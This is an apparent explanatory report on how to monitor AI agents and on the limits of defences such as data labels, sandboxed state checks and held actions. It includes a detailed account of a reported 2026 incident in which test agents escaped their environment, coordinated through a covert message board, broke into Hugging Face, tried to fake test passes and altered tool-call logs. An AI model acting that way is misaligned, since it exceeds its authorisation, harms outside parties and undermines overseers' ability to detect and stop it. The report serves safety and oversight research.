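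An agent's reasoning can include everything its task requires and still leave out what a monitor needs. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) attributes this to training, which shapes the chain of thought to help produce a good answer but does nothing to preserve distinctions that matter only to a monitor. For example, an agent can create a link correctly without considering who should have access to the folder. The paper reports that further training can restore much of the missing information in models whose reasoning had become less informative.

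Giving the monitor more time to reason has had less consistent effects. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6's score for judging whole runs fell from 79.1 without extended reasoning to 75.3 with the largest allowance, while its ability to locate the risky step hardly changed. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 78.6 to 80.3 with a medium allowance, then fell to 78.5 with the largest. These differences are small on 536 runs, but they provide no evidence that longer reasoning alone is enough to improve a monitor.

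Writing an analysis may help a monitor explain a verdict more than it helps the monitor reach one. In *AgentDoG2*, the five versions of the main whole-trajectory guard write no analysis. All five were more accurate overall than the earlier models of the same size that wrote one, though two were ahead by less than one percentage point. But on ATBench, all four AgentDoG-Jev models tested became worse at identifying the source of the risk when they skipped the analysis. A developer could use a fast verdict to select runs and a slower analysis to explain the selected runs to reviewers.

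### When a late verdict still helps

Whether a whole-trajectory monitor can limit the damage depends on what happens between the harmful step and the verdict. If nobody has opened the public link when the monitor flags the run, an employee can withdraw it before the prices leak. If a competitor has already copied them, withdrawing the link only stops others from doing the same. A deleted file may survive in a backup, and an administrator can replace an exposed password, but a sent email or a completed payment to a stranger may be impossible to recover.

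If the agent works for six more hours after step 22, a monitor that waits for the complete record leaves the link public for at least that long. A running summary or a search triggered by the link request could alert the developer within a step or two, even if too late to block the request. For long runs, a developer may therefore want verdicts at regular intervals as well as at the end.

For some failures, a verdict at the end of the run is as useful as an earlier one. If the agent was supposed to revoke a contractor's access after finishing a task, the end of the run is the natural time to check, and a person can still revoke the access if the agent didn't. A late verdict is also soon enough for a false final report, provided the monitor flags it before anyone relies on it. Late verdicts can also prevent later incidents. When one run shows that agents create public links to folders without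 checking their contents, the company can change the permissions for every later run.

None of this helps with an action that can't be undone once it takes effect, such as a payment or an email to an outsider. The monitor has to reach its verdict before then, even if the system has to delay the action.

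## Checking where an action leads

A monitor that has to stop a payment or an email before it takes effect can read the whole run up to that point, but it can also examine what the action would do. A follow-through check examines an action's final destination, the data it moves or the state it leaves behind. In the shared-folder case, the request at step 22 names only a folder, but it lets anyone on the internet read a file of unannounced prices. Checking for that effect doesn't depend on how suspicious the request looks.

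### Following an address to its end

A destination check starts with the address an agent is about to open. The agent's software follows every redirect, tests each address along the way, and sends the monitor the final address and the content loaded from it. The monitor then lets the agent continue, stops it, or asks the user. Because pages and redirects can change between visits, the software repeats the check immediately before the agent relies on the page again.

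A request can leak data even if the page it leads to is harmless. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safse when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a website receives the full URL of each request and commonly logs it. If the URL contains a customer's email address or the title of a private document, the site's owner can read it. The user may never notice, because software can load images and link previews in the background.

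OpenAI considered allowing only well-known sites and gives two reasons why such a list isn't enough. Many trusted sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so a check of only the first domain can approve a request that ends up on an unchecked site. A strict list also produces frequent warnings about harmless sites, so people learn to click through warnings without reading them.

Just before the agent fetches a page, ChatGPT instead compares the page's exact address with an index of public web addresses. A crawler builds this index without access to anyone's conversations or accounts, so an address in the index existed independently of the user and is unlikely to contain the user's data. The agent can open such an address automatically. If the address isn't in the index, the agent has to try another site, or the user gets a warning and decides whether to open it.

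Redirects do less damage under this rule because a public address contains nothing from the conversation that the redirecting site could pass on. The agent may still land on a harmful page. OpenAI says the check does not make a page's content trustworthy or free of harmful instructions, so a monitor has to read the page the agent reaches.

OpenAI calls this mechanism Safe Url. *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) explains that OpenAI checks what leaves the conversation as well as what enters it because filters that classify incoming text usually miss well-developed attacks. These attacks increasingly resemble ordinary messages. One that outside researchers reported in 2025 looked like a routine work email and succeeded in half of the tests.

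OpenAI publishes no rates of missed leaks or needless warnings. The system's design produces some needless warnings, because users have to confirm every link to sites that have asked OpenAI not to catalogue them.

In the shared-folder case, a destination check would have to look up who can open the new link. Anyone can, which might justify asking the employee about it. But people sometimes want agents to publish things, and the destination alone doesn't show that this folder contains confidential prices.

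### Labels that travel with the data

Data-flow tracking provides the missing information by attaching labels to data and carrying them through every step. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present FIDES, a Microsoft system that uses two kinds of label. A confidentiality label lists the people who may read a piece of data, and an integrity label marks the data as trusted or untrusted. If an agent combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people who may read both pieces may read it:

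allowed readers of the result = readers of x ∩ readers of y

Before an action sends data anywhere, the system tests whether

people the action reaches ⊆ people allowed to read the data

Suppose only employees may read the price file, while employees and the outside partner may read the summary. The table shows how this rule would apply to the shared-folder case.

| Action | Who may read the data | Who could read it afterwards | Verdict |
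|---|---|---|---|
| Move the price file to the shared folder (step 2) | Employees | The project team | Allow |
| Save the summary in the folder | Employees and the partner | The project team | Allow |
| Create a public link to the folder (step 22) | Employees, because the folder holds both files | Anyone | Block |

The public link fails the test even though no single action looked wrong. The nineteen steps in between don't affect the result, because the folder keeps its label no matter how much other work the agent does. FIDES also sends the agent a message about the violation, and the agent could then share only the summary.

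This works only if somebody labelled the price file correctly at the start and the developer specified that a link to a folder sends everything inside it. If the system checked only the folder's name, which is not confidential, it would let the link through.

The exact rule matters too. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tests FIDES and its successor with a looser one. An action that sends data may go ahead if everyone who would receive the data is allowed to read it, or if the agent had read nothing untrusted when it chose the action. The second condition is there because such an agent is presumably doing what the user wants.

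That is a sensible defence against planted instructions, but it does not cover accidents. In the shared-folder case, the agent reads only the company's own files. If those count as trusted, the looser rule allows the public link. To block it, the company would have to apply the reader test to every action that sends data, including those in fully trusted runs.

### What FIDES and CaMeL guarantee, and what they cost

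A simple label system soon becomes unusable, because once an agent has read one untrusted email, everything it does afterwards is based on untrusted data and the system blocks most consequential actions. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted results in variables, which the agent can pass to tools without reading their content. If the content needs processing, a separate model without access to tools reads it. FIDES can restrict that model's answer to yes or no, so at most one bit of untrusted information reaches the agent.

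Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, the benchmark for planted instructions. The table shows the percentage of ordinary tasks that agents based on GPT-4o completed when not under attack.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label rules | 75 | 70 | 99 | 93 | 84 |
| Label rules only | 37 | 73 | 38 | 20 | 42 |
| FIDES with label rules | 59 | 41 | 53 | 48 | 50 |

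The rules halved the number of completed tasks, and FIDES recovered only part of the loss. With a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

In return, the rules stopped every attack, while planted instructions succeeded 152 times against the agent without rules. These counts reflect the researchers' manual corrections to the benchmark's scoring. But AgentDojo comes without labels, so the researchers marked every field that any attack in the benchmark used as untrusted. A company has to label its data without knowing where an attack will come from. The result shows that the rules work when the labels are complete, but not how complete real labels would be.

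The formal guarantee, called explicit secrecy, covers direct flows of data but not what an observer could infer from the order or timing of an agent's actions. Costa and colleagues consider a stronger guarantee impractical because it would forbid nearly every publicly visible action once the agent had read anything secret.

CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, separates decisions from data more strictly. One model reads only the user's request and writes a short program for the whole task before any file or web page arrives. Another model, without tools, processes the data. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with where it came from and who may read it. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the interpreter uses these labels to enforce its rules when the program calls a tool. Data can affect which branch of the program runs but cannot add steps to it.

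In the shared-folder case, the reader labels would stop the public link, but the fixed program would not stop it, because the job includes sharing the summary with the partner and the program could well create a link to do that.

Most of the published evidence concerns the fixed program. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), CaMeL resisted all 105 attacks on AgentDojo's Slack tasks even without enforcing rules on labels. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) also tested CaMeL with the rules switched off, in groups of cooperating agents. CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate across five models from 12.9% to 0.2%, though one of the models, GPT-5.5, had resisted every attack without it. These experiments provide little evidence about the reader labels, which are the part that would protect the price file.

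Planning every step in advance, as CaMeL does, can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of an unprotected agent. But on 112 multi-step professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The loss seems to shrink as models improve, but it is still large enough that many companies would hesitate to accept it.

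Agents that work by looking at a screen are a harder case. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to these agents and retained at most 57% of leading models' performance. The plans needed about 40 branches each, compared with four for AgentDojo tasks, because the planner had to anticipate every screen the agent might meet. Reader labels are also difficult to apply, because a click at certain coordinates could send, delete or buy something depending on what is on the screen, whereas a request to send an email names a recipient. False information on the screen can still lead the agent into the wrong branch of its plan.

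The burden can be measured in human approvals as well as in completed tasks. Kolluri and colleagues point out that many companies already require a person to approve every consequential action, and that labels can make some of these approvals unnecessary. With o3-mini, an agent that needed approval for all such actions completed 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks without human help, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 59.1% for its successor, Prudentia.

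Prudentia gives the agent the rules in advance so that it can plan around them. It can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of data instead of approving each action that depends on it. If an email contains ten errands, the user only has to confirm once that the email is genuine. With the model o4-mini, Prudentia required 19.2 approvals across the benchmark, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but its overall completion rate was 73.2%, compared with 75.7% for FIDES.

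### Labels that spread and labels that vanish

Labels tend to accumulate, and once every piece of data carries every label, the labels no longer distinguish anything. In the shared-folder case, if the agent had opened the price file at step 2, a cautious system would have treated everything it wrote afterwards as employees-only. By step 22, the restriction would cover 21 of its 22 actions, and the agent could not send the partner even a summary that never mentions prices. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this accumulation label explosion.

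A company can limit the spread by dividing the work among several agents so that only one handles the confidential file. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* by simulating more than 9,000 tasks. Using more agents reduced the spread, as did concentrating sensitive tools in a few agents, but no arrangement prevented it. The number of connections to monitor could also grow with the square of the number of agents. The simulation used no actual AI models and assumed that a label always passes from input to output, which is the most pessimistic case.

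More precise tracking can remove some labels. In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) estimate which inputs affected an output by examining the model's attention, the mechanism by which it draws on earlier text. When tuned to miss about 1% of real influences, their method removed 44% to 66% of the needless labels. But in the programs they studied, only 12% to 14% of the inputs had no effect on the output, so the method would remove only about 5% to 9% of all labels.

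Over a long run, these misses add up just as false alarms do. A label would have about an 82% chance of still being attached after 20 model calls in a row. A developer who uses such a method gives up part of the guarantee that made labels attractive.

Someone who knows the circumstances must decide about the remaining labels. Kolluri and colleagues let users vouch for untrusted data but not lift confidentiality from a whole document, because whether private information may be released depends on the recipient and the occasion. An employee would instead approve only sending the summary to the partner.

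Labels can also disappear. A system like FIDES keeps them when the agent rewords text, because everything the agent writes inherits the labels of what it has read. But an agent may store a note in its memory and use it days later in a new session, where the label is missing unless the developer saved it with the note. A label may also be lost when a document affects which action the agent takes without any of its text appearing in that action.

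*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces NeuroTaint, an auditing tool for these cases. It records where stored notes came from. To detect an influence on a decision, it removes the suspected source and checks whether the agent would still have taken the same action. On 400 scenarios, NeuroTaint had an F1 of 0.928, compared with 0.522 for a tracker modelled on FIDES. The researchers wrote the scenarios around the kinds of flow that the older method handles badly, so the gap may be smaller in ordinary use. NeuroTaint also works on finished runs, so it can explain a leak but not prevent it.

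Handing work to another agent creates a similar gap. If one agent puts text from a file into its instructions to a second agent, the second treats that text as coming from its user. Peters-Gill and colleagues traced every attack that succeeded against CaMeL in their benchmark to this handover. Their fix sends data through a separate channel with its labels attached, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. With this fix, no attack succeeded, but the completion rate on the professional tasks fell by another 3.2 points on average.

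### Comparing the state before and after

A state check compares files, permissions and accounts before and after the agent's run and lists the differences, without examining the individual steps. A person or a rule-based program then checks whether the task required each change. In the shared-folder case, the list would include the price file's new location and the change in the folder's access from the project team to anyone. These two changes are much easier to review than the agent's 22 steps.

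*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of comparison for commands, whose effects are often hard to predict from their text. The system runs each command in a sandbox and lists the files whose contents or permissions the command changed, along with any it created or deleted. In one test, an agent investigating a fault in an online checkout ran what looked like a routine helper command. The list showed that the command had written to a file that controls remote access to the computer.

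The comparison can only catch changes that the record captures. Chen and colleagues tested this indirectly by undoing an agent's failed step and checking whether the task could continue. When they used the ordinary commands of Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, a median of 73 differences remained, mostly because Git ignores files that nobody has told it to track. The task could not continue in any of 15 trials. When they also deleted the extra files, it could continue in 12 of 15, and the remaining failures came from altered permissions, which Git does not fully restore. A state check based on Git's records would miss similar changes. In the shared-folder case, it would miss the public link, which changes who can open the folder without changing any files.

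State checks compare records of a system from before and after an agent acts, so they miss effects outside that system. Sending an email, for example, doesn't change the company's files. If an agent creates a public link to a file and removes it an hour later, the two records match, although someone may have copied the file in between. On a shared drive, the comparison also mixes the agent's changes with those of colleagues working at the same time. More frequent records would help with the temporary link, and a private copy of the files would keep colleagues' changes out, but neither can recover a sent email.

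### Holding actions until the run has been reviewed

With delayed commitment, the agent prepares its actions but the system carries them out only after a review. Cordon makes changes to files in a private copy, which the agent can read and continue to work on. Messages, uploads and other actions that reach the outside world wait in an outbox. Meanwhile, the system records which results the agent used for which later actions. At the end of the task it checks all of this together and releases the actions only if

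commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, Cₜ) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)

Here T is the task with everything the agent prepared, and Cₜ is what, at the time of release, the user wants, the agent may do and the company's rules allow. The outward actions E must still be in the outbox, and the system must be able to undo the writes W and deletions D. Because the test uses the permissions at the time of release, it also narrows the gap between checking permissions and using them.

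In the shared-folder case, the public link would wait in the outbox while the agent finished its work. A reviewer could trace the link to the folder and the folder to the price file, then cancel the release before anyone outside had access. The reviewer could be a whole-trajectory monitor, since its verdict would now come before the link was released.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 tasks in which the agent would break a rule over several steps. Without protection, all 45 violations took effect. Imitations of existing defences, including tool rules, sandboxes and output filters, prevented 14, detected 5 afterwards and missed 26. Cordon prevented all 45. The researchers designed these tasks around the kinds of violation that Cordon checks for, so the result shows that the mechanism works as intended but doesn't measure how often it would detect unfamiliar kinds of harm. On harmless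 tasks from two standard benchmarks, agents were about as successful with Cordon as without it.

Holding actions for approval can slow work down. When Cordon's test policy approved every held action, the average task took 31.4 seconds instead of 25.6, or 22.7% longer. When it rejected risky actions, tasks took slightly less time than without Cordon because the runs ended earlier. These decisions followed a fixed policy, whereas an employee who has to notice the request and look into it could easily take minutes or hours.

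*MemTX* (2026) divides an agent's tools into reversible and irreversible ones and checks only calls to the irreversible ones. For example, a customer service agent can look things up and write drafts freely, but it cannot pay a refund until it has committed to the finding that the customer is entitled to one. If three of 50 tool calls are irreversible, a monitor has to review the run three times instead of 50, which avoids most of the rereading when the record is long.

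Developers can easily misjudge which actions can be undone. Withdrawing a public link to a folder doesn't remove the copies people could have made while it was live. A developer who overlooks those copies might well treat link creation as reversible and leave it unchecked. Whether an action is checked has to depend on what it releases, so the system needs labels or some other record of what the folder contains.

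Some actions also cannot wait until the end of the run. If the agent needs a supplier's answer to continue, someone has to release its question after seeing only part of the run. Once the system has released an action, it may be unable to undo it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, found that rollback was the rarest capability among the systems it covered, and that no internal mechanism can repair an irreversible outside effect such as a payment.

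### Harms that remain uncovered

The table applies the four designs to the shared-folder case and to three problems from earlier sections.

| Case | Destination check | Data labels | State comparison | Delayed commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public link to the folder with the prices | Shows that anyone can open it, but not what it contains | Block it, under the strict reader rule | Shows it, perhaps too late | Can stop it, if the review connects the link with the file |
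| An approved email tool starts adding a hidden recipient | Misses it | Miss it | Misses it | Misses it |
| A website shows AI agents a false résumé | Misses it without a second copy of the page | Mark the résumé as untrusted, but not as false | Misses it | Misses it |
| An agent forgets to revoke a contractor's access | Misses it | Miss it | Shows it, if someone has specified how the accounts should look | Has no action to hold, though the review may notice |

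All four miss the hidden recipient because the tool adds it after the checks. FIDES and Prudentia rely on tools behaving as described, and Cordon's guarantees cover only effects that the system can observe. Even a list of permitted servers would not have stopped the postmark-mcp theft, because the extra copy was part of an email that the agent had good reason to send.

These designs also don't catch mistakes that break no rule about data. If an agent pays the right supplier ten times the correct amount, the destination is correct, the supplier may read everything in the message, and the task required that kind of change to the account balance. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that labels do not protect against a model that misunderstands its task or makes something up. To catch the wrong amount, a monitor or a person has to compare the payment with the invoice before the money leaves.

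## What deployed monitoring covered in the 2026 OpenAI incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had monitors that read agents' reasoning and actions, but they were not running on these tests, so they could not catch the escape or the break-in.

On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, and METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying about 1,300 agent transcripts. OpenAI set the period they could study and could remove confidential details from their text.

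### From the first notes to the link with Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit a security flaw in a given program. OpenAI had given them no internet access and no way to communicate with one another. But they could reach an internal service that supplied software packages, and agents had been using it since May to leave each other notes.

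| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One left a note during a training run, asking others for a missing file | |
| 26 May | Some reached the internet without permission | Around this time, an internal team noticed the notes and the internet access |
| 27 June | Some probed OpenAI's internal network, which set off a security alert | Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop |
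| 4–5 July | Their heavy use brought down the package service | Staff found that someone had taken administrator control of it, and began repairs |
| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed the tests |
| 8 July | Some got back on the internet and set up a new message board | |
| 9 July | Some broke into an application that a customer ran on Modal, a cloud company | |
| 11–13 July | Hundreds took part in breaking into Hugging Face | Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July |
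| 19 July | Some attacked OpenAI's own research systems, which set off another alert | Staff began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | | OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion |

The alert on 19 July came more than eight days after the agents first obtained confidential data from Hugging Face's systems. It concerned a separate attack on OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI reports no alert about the Hugging Face intrusion. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's systems, the company might have learned of its part in the intrusion only from Hugging Face, whose investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server.

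Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. METR examined 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak and estimated that about 60 were mainly trying to learn how ExploitGym was scored so that they could fake a pass. They expected a scorer to read their transcripts and reject any solution obtained improperly. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

### The safeguards that were switched off

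OpenAI ran the models in these evaluations without the safeguards that its customers' agents have, because it wanted to measure their full ability. Those safeguards include classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests, standing instructions to stay within bounds, and auto-review, in which a second model checks certain actions before they run. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's chain-of-thought monitors already covered many training runs and most internal coding work, but did not run on these evaluations. That left ordinary security software, which watches networks and accounts, and the staff who answered its alerts. The incident is therefore not an example of a first-step monitor passing a run that later turned harmful.

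Inspecting the first step would probably have added little. OpenAI says its production classifiers would have flagged the models' ExploitGym answers as unsafe. But ExploitGym consists of authorised attacks on practice software, so a classifier that flags those answers flags harmless runs as well as harmful ones. Turning the classifiers on would have prevented the intrusion only by stopping the whole test.

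### Early signs and the decisions that followed

OpenAI staff had seen both the notes and the forbidden internet access more than six weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face. On 27 June, staff also found that agents in the ExploitGym run were using the package service as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network, but still advised that the run could continue. OpenAI now says that some of these signs should have triggered an earlier response.

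On 5 July, staff treated the problem as a break-in through a flaw in one program. They removed the agents' shared login, blocked the known route, and rebuilt the service. These repairs did not change what the agents tended to do when they were stuck. The tests resumed on 7 July, and just after midnight agents reached the internet again by another route.

OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. They had about as much context as a step-level monitor without history. It is hard to say whether the decision on 27 June was careless, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how many similar alerts its on-call staff handled that month or how many turned out to be harmless.

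### How participation grew during long runs

From 7 July, OpenAI started at least tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for days. METR estimates that about 1,200 used the main message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. If there were at least 20,000 agents, no more than about 6% used the board and no more than about 3.5% joined the attack.

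The agent that founded this board discovered that it could write to the package service, but took seven hours to conclude that its task was impossible and use this ability to ask other agents for help. A monitor that read only the agent's first few steps would have seen it starting its assigned task.

OpenAI found that agents were more likely to use the message board when they were allowed more reasoning. Agents were also more likely to discuss harder tasks there. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved.

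Risk was not concentrated at the start of a run, but it did not necessarily rise from hour to hour. If each agent has a 1% chance of finding the board in any given hour, about 10% of agents will have found it after ten hours and just over half after three days, even though the hourly risk never changes. The board also grew, so agents that started on 10 July had more to find than those that started on 8 July. On 11 July, the share of the board's agents taking part in the attack jumped from about 20% to over 90% after one agent confirmed that a method worked. A discovery in one run could therefore suddenly change an agent's behaviour in another, at any step.

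A whole-trajectory monitor that waited for the runs to end would have been too late. Many of the agents stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July, about 21 hours after Hugging Face's systems first disclosed confidential data.

A monitor that read each run separately would also have missed some connections between runs. On 10 July, one agent found Hugging Face users' login details on the public internet and posted them on the board, which let agents in other runs use them. But single runs contained plenty of evidence, because the agents reasoned openly about what they were doing. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR found that agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task but rarely held back for that reason. A few refused to take part. None of the agents METR studied tried to alert a person, and only three to six considered it.

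### Testing monitors on the recorded runs

After the incident, OpenAI applied auto-review to recordings of the agents' runs. In every run tested, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. This is the best evidence from the incident for checking each action, but it supports detection more strongly than prevention. Suppose a reviewer flags 80% of dangerous actions, its errors are independent, and a run contains ten such actions. It will almost certainly flag at least one, which is enough to draw attention to the run, but it will block all ten in only 11% of runs.

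This difference matters because these agents are so persistent. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) points out that blocking monitors generally stop only individual actions, so an agent can keep looking for another way. OpenAI calls its experiments preliminary and doesn't report the number of runs or the reviewer's false positive rate. That rate would be especially informative for ExploitGym, because even the authorised actions there are attacks.

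OpenAI makes the stronger claim that its current chain-of-thought monitors, had they been running, would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, given how openly the agents reasoned. The agents had regained internet access about three days before the break-in, so the claim would hold even if the monitors had taken two days to notice the activity.

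But this test had the benefit of hindsight. OpenAI says it used the investigation's findings to improve its monitor's recall for the kinds of behaviour in the incident. If the deployed system includes those improvements, testing it on the same incident may overstate how well it would detect a new one. A fairer test would use the monitors as they stood on 7 July, or try the current ones on a different kind of incident. OpenAI doesn't report how many false alarms the system would have raised in the other runs that week. An earlier alert also might not have ended the tests, since staff had correctly traced the one on 27 June and let the run continue.

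It is also unclear how far a monitor could have trusted the logs it read. METR found that agents had altered the recorded results of some tool calls in at least 96 of its transcripts, in what appeared to be small and obvious experiments. But OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors read. These statements could both be true if the monitors read different logs from the ones METR received, but neither account explains the difference. The agents showed little sign of trying to hide their reasoning, which gives a chain-of-thought monitor some advantage here.

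Reading runs of this length is also expensive. METR used about $400,000 worth of AI credits, or roughly $300 per transcript, including several passes over the same material. Its researchers had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, which they found were often unreliable.

### New coverage and response targets

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in evaluations or reinforcement learning. For its more capable Astra-class models, it requires monitoring for all tool use. The monitors examine reasoning, individual actions and sequences of actions. These rules would have covered the July tests. OpenAI eventually aims to monitor all work in which a model has access to tools.

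OpenAI also aims for the system to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity is discovered. For the most severe alerts, it then expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under this rule, staff would have needed a reason to let the 27 June run continue, which they did because they saw no need to stop it. OpenAI is also working on stopping tests automatically if nobody responds.

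Together, the targets allow about an hour between a monitor finding a problem and a pause, but they don't limit how long the monitor takes to find it. Pistillo and colleagues infer from OpenAI's publications that its monitors review a conversation within about 30 minutes after it ends. That is quick for a short coding session, but it would be far too slow for a run that lasts several days unless the monitors also read unfinished runs.

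Much of the delay can also come after detection. On 19 July, OpenAI took five and a half hours from the alert to begin stopping the tests, and in that time the agents read 956 stored keys and other secrets. Pistillo and colleagues describe another case, which OpenAI disclosed in September, in which an agent reached an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Nearly 90% of the delay came after the review started, and an instant alarm would have saved at most 15 minutes.

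### What outsiders need to know

Before July, outsiders could not have learned from an overall coverage figure that OpenAI was running these tests without its monitors. GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of agents' output they monitor for each type of use. The breakdown matters because in June OpenAI could have reported high coverage of its internal coding work while its coverage of ExploitGym was zero.

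Companies test their offline monitors with synthetic attacks, transcripts written to contain the kind of harm a monitor should find. GovAI also wants to know how many of these transcripts reach a human reviewer. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag them, but later filters may discard a flagged transcript before anyone reads it. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently. GovAI considers this weak evidence, since employees may notice only obvious misbehaviour.

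Reviewers can also overlook an attack that reaches them, so GovAI asks how often they escalate synthetic attacks. Suppose a company monitors 90% of its runs and its monitors flag 90% of the attacks in them. If the filters pass half of the flagged attacks to reviewers, who recognise 80% of those, about 32% of all attacks lead to a response. The company could still truthfully report that its monitors detect 90% of attacks in monitored runs. These rates also mean little unless the synthetic attacks resemble real ones.

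The filters pass only a small fraction of transcripts on for further review. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand. From this, Pistillo and colleagues calculate that the company's most-used internal platform produces 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. People review about 50 of the flagged transcripts each week, or one in 2,000, which is at most one in a million of all transcripts. For OpenAI, they estimate that between 0.001% and 0.01% of internal coding runs went on to further review. The two companies' figures cover different kinds of work and stages of review, so they don't show which company checks more carefully.

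Fifty reviews a week could be enough if the filters discarded only false alarms, but Anthropic says it did not extensively evaluate the summarising and human review steps. Anthropic could check a random sample of discarded flags, but the sample would have to be large. Even if reviewers found no real problems in a sample of 300, about 1% of all discarded flags could still be real problems, or around 1,000 transcripts a week.

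The table compares what the two companies have disclosed.

| What outsiders need to know | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Share of output monitored | "Most" settings, without an exact figure | Near-complete on its most-used internal platform |
| Share of synthetic attacks that reach human review | Not published | Not published |
| Delay before detection or review | A target of 30 minutes for notifying staff | Human review almost always within a week, and within a few days in early deployments |

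A review within a week might have come too late, because Hugging Face shut the agents out five days after they regained internet access on 8 July.

A surge of alerts could make the delay much longer. At 50 reviews a week, reading one flagged transcript from each of the 1,200 agents on the message board would take 24 weeks. Reviewers could have stopped every ExploitGym run after reading a few transcripts, though, and OpenAI is building tools to halt all runs of one test at once. A surge from many unrelated tasks would be harder to stop, because halting one task wouldn't halt the others.

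Pistillo and colleagues propose planting known flaws in agents' work and counting how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers who receive the monitors' alerts. American airport security does something similar when it adds fake images of weapons to screeners' X-ray displays. Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the human reviewers. They work at Apollo Research, which has an interest in the idea because it has run tests of this kind on Anthropic's and OpenAI's action monitors.

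Published figures are also easier to trust if someone outside the company can check them. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, recommend that independent evaluators work inside AI companies with much the same access as employees and publish a detailed report at least quarterly. In March 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting such evaluators.

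The agreed scope of METR's work at OpenAI after the incident excluded the effectiveness of safeguards, and METR's researchers did not see OpenAI's report before publication. Their findings therefore neither confirm nor contradict OpenAI's claim that its current monitors would have raised an alert more than a day before the break-in.
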